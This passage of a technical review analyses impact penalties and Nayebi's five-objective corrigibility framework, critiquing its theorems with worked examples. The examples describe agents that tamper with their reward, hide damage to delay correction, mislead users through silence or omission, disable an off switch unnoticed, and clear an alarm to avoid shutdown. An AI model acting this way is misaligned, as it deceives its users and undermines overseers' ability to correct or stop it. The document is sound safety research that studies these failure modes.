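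| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

One arbitrary number protected a surprising amount. Turner and colleagues suspect this is because destroying patterns lowers the agent's prospects for most goals at once, so the damage will show up under almost any goal. Their other results fit this explanation less well. Adding more auxiliary goals made the agent perform worse, though it had helped in the small grids. An agent with a cruder penalty on any change from the starting state caused fewer side effects than AUP on two of the tasks without random cells, but earned less reward. On the task with random cells, it wandered about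 and usually earned nothing.

These tests don't show what happens to an unseen vase. The auxiliary reward came from images, which is closer to real conditions than a list of states, but the images contained the green cells. If goals are correlated, a penalty can protect something that isn't part of any goal, as long as the damage affects what the agent can later see or do. Breaking a vase that never appears in an image and never gets in the agent's way would not change the auxiliary reward. Turner and colleagues write that AUP "has not yet been evaluated in partially observable domains".

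### Side effects as a hidden-goal problem

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) models the problem an impact penalty solves as an assistance game. The agent doesn't know the true reward function R, which the human reveals at some later time. The game is formally a POMDP, but only the goal is hidden, and both players see the state of the world.

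If the human has a fixed probability p of revealing the goal at each step, the best policy until then is the one that maximises

(1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V_R(s)],

with future rewards discounted by (1 − p)γ per step. V_R(s) is the most the agent could earn from state s once it knew that the goal was R, and both averages run over the goals that the agent thinks possible. The first term rewards the agent for doing what is probably wanted, and the second for staying able to do whatever turns out to be wanted. Suppose one possible goal in ten needs the vase, and breaking it would lower the value of that goal by 100. Breaking it then lowers the second average by 10. With p = 0.1, the agent loses 1 per step until the human reveals the goal, or about 10 in all if γ is close to 1.

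The researchers tested AUP by this standard in two small grids, revealing the goal to the agent after ten steps. In the first grid, where the agent could irreversibly push a crate into a corner, the agent with the penalty did better than one without it on 78% of 1,000 random goals. In the second, where the agent could bump into a person, it did better on 49%. The researchers don't know why the results differed. The penalty raised the score by 472 in the first grid and 495 in the second when the true goal was to finish the task without the side effect, and lowered it by only 2 and 20 when the true goal was the exact opposite.

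The derivation relies only on averages, so it would also work for an agent that has a belief about the state instead of seeing it. But breaking the vase would then count against an action only to the extent that the agent believed the vase was there. The problem would also become much harder to solve. With a visible state and a fixed p, the game reduces to an MDP, which can be solved efficiently, whereas solving a POMDP is PSPACE-hard in general.

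A further assumption rules out concealment by making the time at which the human reveals the goal independent of anything that has happened. But in the camera example, the owner corrects the robot when she finds a broken vase, so hiding the pieces delays the correction. Turner and colleagues do warn that an agent that protects its own ability to achieve goals might prevent people from correcting it.

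### Work from 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have since published a test of AUP or relative reachability on an agent that can't see the state. Recent work has mostly changed what the penalty measures or how strong it is. For example, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) penalizes an agent for the average loss across several imagined value functions, compared with doing nothing, but still computes these losses from the state.

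Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with scores from a panel of overseers, such as smaller language models. The penalty on an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a safe default action. After each step, the system observes the loss ℓ, a number from 0 to 1 for how bad the outcome was, and adjusts the weight of the penalty:

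λ_new = λ + η(ℓ − α),

where α is the target loss rate and η is the step size. They prove that the average loss ends up no higher than α, whatever situations the agent meets. In a text adventure game with a target of 10%, the rate of avoidable ethical violations was 10.9%, compared with 21.5% without the penalty.

The theorem requires exact observation of each loss, although random errors that average to zero, or a limited delay, do little harm. An unseen breakage is a different kind of error because it always makes the loss look smaller. If a system detects only half of all losses and holds those to a target of 10%, the true rate can reach 20%. If the agent can choose which losses go undetected, the true rate has no useful limit.

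The proof also requires every action other than the default to have a penalty above zero. Suppose no overseer knows about the vase in the corner, so the short way gets the same scores as the default. Its penalty is then zero, and no weight λ can deter the robot from taking it. If the owner reports each broken vase afterwards, λ keeps rising, and the robot gives up harmless actions but still breaks vases.

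Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure what people can achieve instead of what the agent can. For each goal that a person might have, the robot estimates the discounted probability C that she would attain it. Her power is

log₂ Σ C²

over all possible goals, so a person who can attain any one of four goals for certain has a power of 2 bits. The estimate uses a model of how people actually behave, including what they know. If the robot hides two of her four options and she therefore never takes them, her power falls to 1 bit, even though nothing has happened to the options themselves. This gives the robot a reason to keep people informed, which relative reachability and AUP don't, because they measure only the agent's own abilities.

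Heitzig and Potham still calculate power from the states in the robot's world model. If that model leaves out the vase in the corner, it also leaves out everything the owner might have wanted to do with the vase, so breaking it doesn't reduce her measured power.

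## Ranked objectives proved under partial observability

A large enough task reward can outweigh an impact penalty. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi ranks the task last of five objectives, after deference, a working off switch, truthfulness and low impact. The main theorem covers a version of the partially observable off-switch game. Nayebi calls the framework the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in that game.

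### An impossibility result for single rewards

Nayebi first argues that no single reward can do the job. The argument concerns an agent that maximises a discounted sum of rewards in a POMDP with three features:

- Shutting down brings a reward of 0 forever.
- A tampering action replaces every later reward with a constant more than twice the highest ordinary reward.
- Some states are catastrophic for people but still bring a positive reward.

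No reward function meets all five formal desiderata of Soares and colleagues across all such environments. Suppose ordinary rewards are at most 1 per step, tampering fixes the reward at 2.1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Tampering is worth 21, working without tampering at most 10, and shutdown 0, so the agent tampers if it can and otherwise keeps running.

In a talk on the paper, Nayebi described this as basically a formal version of the paperclip maximiser, the thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. The result follows mostly from its premises, because a reward function that gives catastrophes a positive value and shutdown no value already ranks catastrophe above shutdown.

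It is also odd that Nayebi's own agent maximises a single number, the weighted sum of its five objectives. Nayebi answers that the gaps between the weights make the sum behave like a ranking. That seems right, but then the sum avoids the impossibility result because of what it rewards, not because it has five parts. If an action could replace the sum with a larger number, this agent would have the same reason to take it. Nayebi suggests penalising any change to the agent's objectives, but the agent would incur that penalty once and collect the inflated reward at every later step.

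### The five objectives and their weights

In Nayebi's version of the game, the agent can send a message before it acts, waits or switches itself off. Let E′ be the agent's expectation after its move and the human's reply, and E∅ its expectation of what would have happened if it had done nothing. The objectives, from highest to lowest, are:

1. **Deference.** U₁ is 1 if the agent waits, and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off.
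2. **Switch access.** U₂ = −|E∅[w] − E′[w]|, where w is 1 if the off switch works and 0 if it doesn't.
3. **Truthfulness.** U₃ is 1 if every sentence the agent sends is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact.** U₄ = −(1/k) Σᵢ |E∅[uᵢ] − E′[uᵢ]|, where u₁ to u_k are auxiliary goals with values between 0 and 1.
5. **The task.** U₅ is the value of the action if it goes ahead, and the value of shutdown if it doesn't.

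The fourth objective adapts attainable utility preservation to an agent that doesn't see the state. The agent maximises α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, with the weights in decreasing order. If task values lie between −B and B, and c is the size of the smallest impact penalty above zero, the weights must also satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅,

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅,

α₄ > 2Bα₅/c.

With B = 5 and c = 1/2, for example, weights of 70, 50, 40, 30 and 1 meet all three conditions.

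### Why the agent waits whatever anyone knows

The proof compares the worst that can happen if the agent waits with the best that can happen if it doesn't. An agent that waits scores at least

α₁ − α₃ − α₄ − Bα₅,

even if it lies, has the largest possible impact and gets the worst task result. An agent that acts alone or switches itself off scores at most

−α₁ + α₃ + Bα₅.

The first condition on the weights makes the first number larger. In the example, waiting scores at least −5 and anything else scores at most −25.

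Neither bound depends on what the agent or the human has observed. The agent therefore waits whatever private information each side has, and however often the human makes mistakes. In the File Deletion Game, only the user knows her system version and only the agent knows the type of script. Garber and colleagues' best agent ran legacy scripts without asking, but Nayebi's agent asks about every script, even if the user is given more information or the agent less. Nayebi's agent can also decide to wait without solving the NP-complete problem of finding the best pair of policies.

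An agent predictably waits when waiting brings the largest reward, and a designer can set up this reward without knowing what the human wants or what either side will see. No result about agents that only share the human's payoff provides a way to secure deference without that knowledge. Deference also doesn't have to lower the user's payoff. In the File Deletion Game, an agent that reports the type of script and always waits still earns the highest possible payoff.

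The agent waits even when it knows the action would be disastrous, because switching itself off scores as badly as acting alone. It then relies on the user to refuse, so what she learns from its messages matters a great deal.

### When the agent learns its objectives imperfectly

A second theorem allows for errors. Let ε_plan be the most the agent's policy falls short of the best one, and ε_model the largest error in its learned version of the weighted sum. The probability of failure is then at most

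(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) · (ε_plan + 4ε_model),

where the margins are

Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅,

Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅,

Δ₃ = cα₄ − 2Bα₅.

The agent fails if it acts alone, switches itself off, says something false or has any measured impact. The example weights give margins of 20, 40 and 5. If planning errors lose at most 0.1 and the learned score is never off by more than 0.05, the failure bound is about 8%.

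The paper's abstract refers to learning each objective to a small mean squared error, but the theorem requires the learned score to be close to the true one in every possible history, which is much harder to achieve. If the learned score counts a false sentence as true in just one history, it is off by 2α₃, which is 80 in the example. The bound on the probability of failure then rises to 88, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The bound exceeds 1 with any permitted weights, because Δ₂ is always smaller than 2α₃.

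### Truth about a state that nobody sees

Such mistakes are likely because truthfulness depends on the actual state, which both the agent and the human observe only partially. An honest mistake scores −1 and a lucky guess scores 1.

If the agent's check of a script's type is right 99% of the time, naming the type raises the expected payoff in the File Deletion Game from 1 to about 1.97. The 1% chance of a false sentence lowers the agent's expected score by 0.02 · 40 = 0.8, which is less than the gain of about 0.97, so the agent names the type and is sometimes wrong. But according to the theorem, every message is true. The proof replaces each false sentence with a true one, which an agent can do only if it knows which sentences are false. The agent could avoid this problem by reporting the result of its check instead, since the formal language includes statements about the agent's observations,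 but this works as well only if the user gives the report as much weight as a direct statement of the type.

Whoever trains the agent has the same difficulty. The first version of the paper suggested scoring truthfulness by checking claims against retrieved documents. This can catch a false claim about a public fact, but no document records whether a particular user's script will crash her computer. A grader who can't observe that will sometimes reward a false reassurance, as the raters in Lang and colleagues' analysis did. The latest version no longer calls the framework implementable and says it isn't a turn-key solution for current language models.

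The agent can also satisfy truthfulness by saying nothing. In the earlier case, 70% of users have version 2.0, and an agent rewarded for every script that runs gains by calling every script modern. Nayebi's agent won't lie, but it can get the same result by staying silent. Users with version 2.0 then approve every script, because an unknown script is worth 2 to them on average, and the others refuse. The agent scores no higher on the four higher objectives by speaking, and it earns more task reward by staying silent, so it stays silent.

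Nayebi acknowledges that a truthful message can leave out crucial information and relies on the impact penalty to prevent harm from omissions. But that penalty measures changes in what the agent expects of the world, not how well informed the user is.

### An off switch that the agent misunderstands

U₂ compares two of the agent's expectations, so it protects the switch only as well as the agent understands it. For example, a user might approve a robot's plan to move a cabinet when neither of them knows that the switch's cable runs behind it. If the robot cuts the cable, U₂ is 0 because the switch still works in the robot's model. If the robot had assigned a 20% chance to cutting the cable, U₂ would have been −0.2. This is the same problem as the vase in the dark corner. Nayebi suggests using separate monitors to estimate what would have happened without the agent, which helps if the monitors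 can observe the cable.

Even when the agent's model is correct, the formula penalizes repairs. It uses the absolute difference, so repairing a broken switch scores −1, the same as breaking a working one. With the example weights, a repair lowers the agent's score by 50, which no task result could offset. The agent therefore has a strong reason not to propose the repair that the informal criteria require, and it still counts as truthful if it says nothing about the fault.

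### Counting the user's answer as impact

The agent can also incur an impact penalty just by learning something. Suppose the only auxiliary goal in the File Deletion Game is to install an app that needs version 2.0, so its value is 1 on version 2.0 and 0 on version 1.0. The agent doesn't know the version, so it expects 0.5 if it does nothing. Instead, it reports the type of script and waits. If the script is modern, the user approves it on 2.0 and refuses it on 1.0. If the script is legacy code, she does the opposite. In both cases, the agent learns the version from her answer, and its expectation moves to 0 or 1. The penalty is therefore always 0.5, even though the version hasn't changed.

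The proof doesn't handle this case because it assumes that the agent can always find a truthful message with no impact. The theorem concludes that U₄ is 0, but no policy makes U₄ 0 here if the user understands how the agent chooses its messages. Her answer conceals her version only if she would approve on both versions, which requires her to put the chance of a modern script between 1/6 and 3/8. Half of all scripts are modern, so her estimates must average 1/2 across the agent's messages, and at least one message must leave her estimate outside that range. Nayebi writes that the proofs don't need any specific choice of auxiliary goals, so this goal is a fair test.

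The agent still waits, because the argument for waiting allows for the largest possible penalty. But the bound on failure is wrong in this game, because an agent with no errors has a measured impact every time, and under the bound the probability of that is zero.

The false impact can also change what the agent tells people. Suppose some users approve any script that the agent truthfully describes as having passed its tests. Their approval reveals nothing about their version, so the penalty is 0, and they earn 1/2 on average. If the agent told them the type of script, they would earn 2, but their answers would reveal the version and lower the agent's score by 0.5 · 30 = 15. So the agent mentions the tests but not the type. The condition α₄ > 2Bα₅/c guarantees this choice because it makes even the smallest penalty outweigh any difference in task value. More auxiliary goals make each false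 impact smaller, but α₄ must then be larger to meet the condition.

Nayebi has revised the comparison once. In the first version of the paper, doing nothing left the world as it was. In the latest version, the world can change without the agent, so the agent isn't penalised for changes that would have happened anyway. Neither comparison uses the user's answer to estimate what would have happened without the agent. Using it would fix the example, because once the agent knows that the version is 2.0, it also knows that the version would have been 2.0 if it had done nothing, and the two expectations agree.

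Real effects would still be a problem after that repair. If one of the auxiliary goals needs the files that the user wants to delete, deleting them counts as impact even though she approved it. Ordinary attainable utility preservation weighs such a penalty against the task, but here the penalty always takes priority, so the agent prefers any truthful message that will make her refuse. The latest version mentions a variant that ignores impact up to a threshold τ, to handle very small penalties. A threshold high enough to let the agent delete the files would also let it do anything else that has the same measured impact.

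### Benefit still requires vigilance

Waiting for a human doesn't help if she makes bad decisions. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent, using an example in which acting is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The agent meets every requirement of the single-round theorem, but the human gets −2, which is worse than the −1 she would get from shutdown.

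To show that the five objectives benefit the human on average, Nayebi adds two of Carey and Everitt's conditions, that the human is vigilant and that shutdown does no harm on average. The result then follows from Carey and Everitt's Proposition 6. According to the talk, this benefit depends on the human's policy, even though the agent's decision to wait does not.

The guarantee therefore depends again on the assumption that the human knows the agent's policy. The users who approved every script on version 2.0 were vigilant, because they knew that silence was uninformative and that an unknown script was still worth running. They gained 1.4 on average, which is less than the 2.2 they would have gained with full reports but enough for the guarantee. Suppose instead that every user has version 1.0 and takes silence to mean that the script is safe. An agent rewarded for running scripts stays silent,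 so the users approve everything and lose 1 per script on average. They are worse off than if they had shut the agent down, even though it waited every time and never lied.

### Many rounds

Nayebi's third theorem extends the guarantee to many rounds. Any subagent the agent creates inherits the five objectives by definition, which satisfies the requirement that successors obey shutdown commands. The theorem has two conditions that are much more restrictive than they look, and the version published in February 2026 keeps both.

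**The discount factor.** An agent that plans ahead might break a rule now for the sake of later rewards. To exclude this, the theorem requires each of the margins Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ to exceed

2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) · γ/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. Since c is at most 1, Δ₃ is less than α₄. The weights are in decreasing order, so the sum in brackets is more than 4α₄. The condition therefore requires α₄ > 8α₄ · γ/(1 − γ), which holds only if γ is below 1/9. Taking the condition on Δ₁ into account lowers the limit to 1/11. The agent must then care less than a tenth as much about the next round as about the current one. By comparison, Turner and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.996 in their experiments on impact penalties.

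The first version's appendix puts the limit on the discount factor at 1/3 when c = 1. It does this by raising α₄ alone, although the ranking then forces α₁, α₂ and α₃ up as well. For larger discount factors, it suggests clipping the rewards to a narrower range, but this also shrinks the margins. If every reward lies between −K and K, no margin can exceed 2K, so the condition fails for any discount factor of 1/2 or more.

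The condition matters in practice because the reward for deference can give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose an alarm has gone off, and the operator will shut the agent down this round whatever it proposes. If the agent clears the alarm without asking, she will approve its proposals from then on. The formula for U₁ gives 0 when the agent makes no move, so an agent that has been shut down earns nothing more for deference. With γ = 0.9, waiting earns α₁ once. Clearing the alarm loses α₁ now but earns close to 9α₁ over a long run of later rounds, for a total of about 8α₁. The agent therefore clears the alarm, and on this objective alone it does so whenever γ is above 2/3.

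A commenter on Nayebi's *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, which summarises this work, raised a related worry that ranked preferences work only if the agent is short-sighted. Nayebi replied that the four safety objectives are tests of a single step, so discounting never weakens them. But the agent in the theorem maximises the discounted sum of all five objectives, and that agent clears the alarm. Nayebi's reply would hold for an agent that chose the best move by the safety objectives in each round and looked ahead only for the task. The commenter agreed that the formal scheme achieves what they wanted and thought the challenge was to build an AI that is short-sighted in the right way. Hudson's transformed agent, which maximises only its immediate reward, shows one way to specify such a goal. Another remedy would be to keep rewarding the agent for deference after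 it has shut down, much as utility indifference does.

**The benefit bound.** Let g be the lowest expected task value in any round in which the agent breaks no rule, and let B be the highest value the task can have. The theorem guarantees that the human does at least as well as with immediate shutdown if the total error is below a limit proportional to g − B. Nayebi notes that this is informative only if g is at least B, but g can't exceed B. If g is less than B, the limit is negative and no agent can meet it. If g equals B, every round has to be perfect and the permitted error is zero.

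The problem comes from a step in the proof that assumes shutdown could be worth B in every round. If shutdown is worth 0 instead, the same argument shows that the human benefits as long as the probability of failure is at most g/(B + g). With B = 5 and g = 1, that limit is one in six. The benefit part of the theorem therefore looks repairable, but as published it allows no chance of failure. The online discussion doesn't directly address either condition.

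The theorem also includes a meter of lost human control, which runs from 0 to 1. If the agent breaks no rule, the probability that the meter passes a level λ within T rounds is at most e^(−λ²/(2T)). For λ = 0.9 and T = 100, the bound is 99.6%, so it guarantees very little.

### Checking an agent after tampering

All of these results assume that the agent still has the five objectives. Nayebi also considers agents that an attacker may have modified, and proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, one could build an agent that does nothing but run the program until it halts, and then misbehaves. Deciding whether that agent ever misbehaves would reveal whether the program ever halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this for every program. The result covers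 all possible agents over unlimited time, so it doesn't rule out a proof about one agent whose design makes it easy to analyse.

Nayebi claims that an efficient randomised test can decide whether the probability of a violation within a limited number of steps is zero. The proof in the first version simulates the agent repeatedly and declares it safe if the estimated rate of violations is below 1/4, so an agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would normally pass. More simulations can show that violations are rare, but not that they never happen. The simulator also has to contain the true state, because otherwise the test can't determine whether the agent's messages were true.
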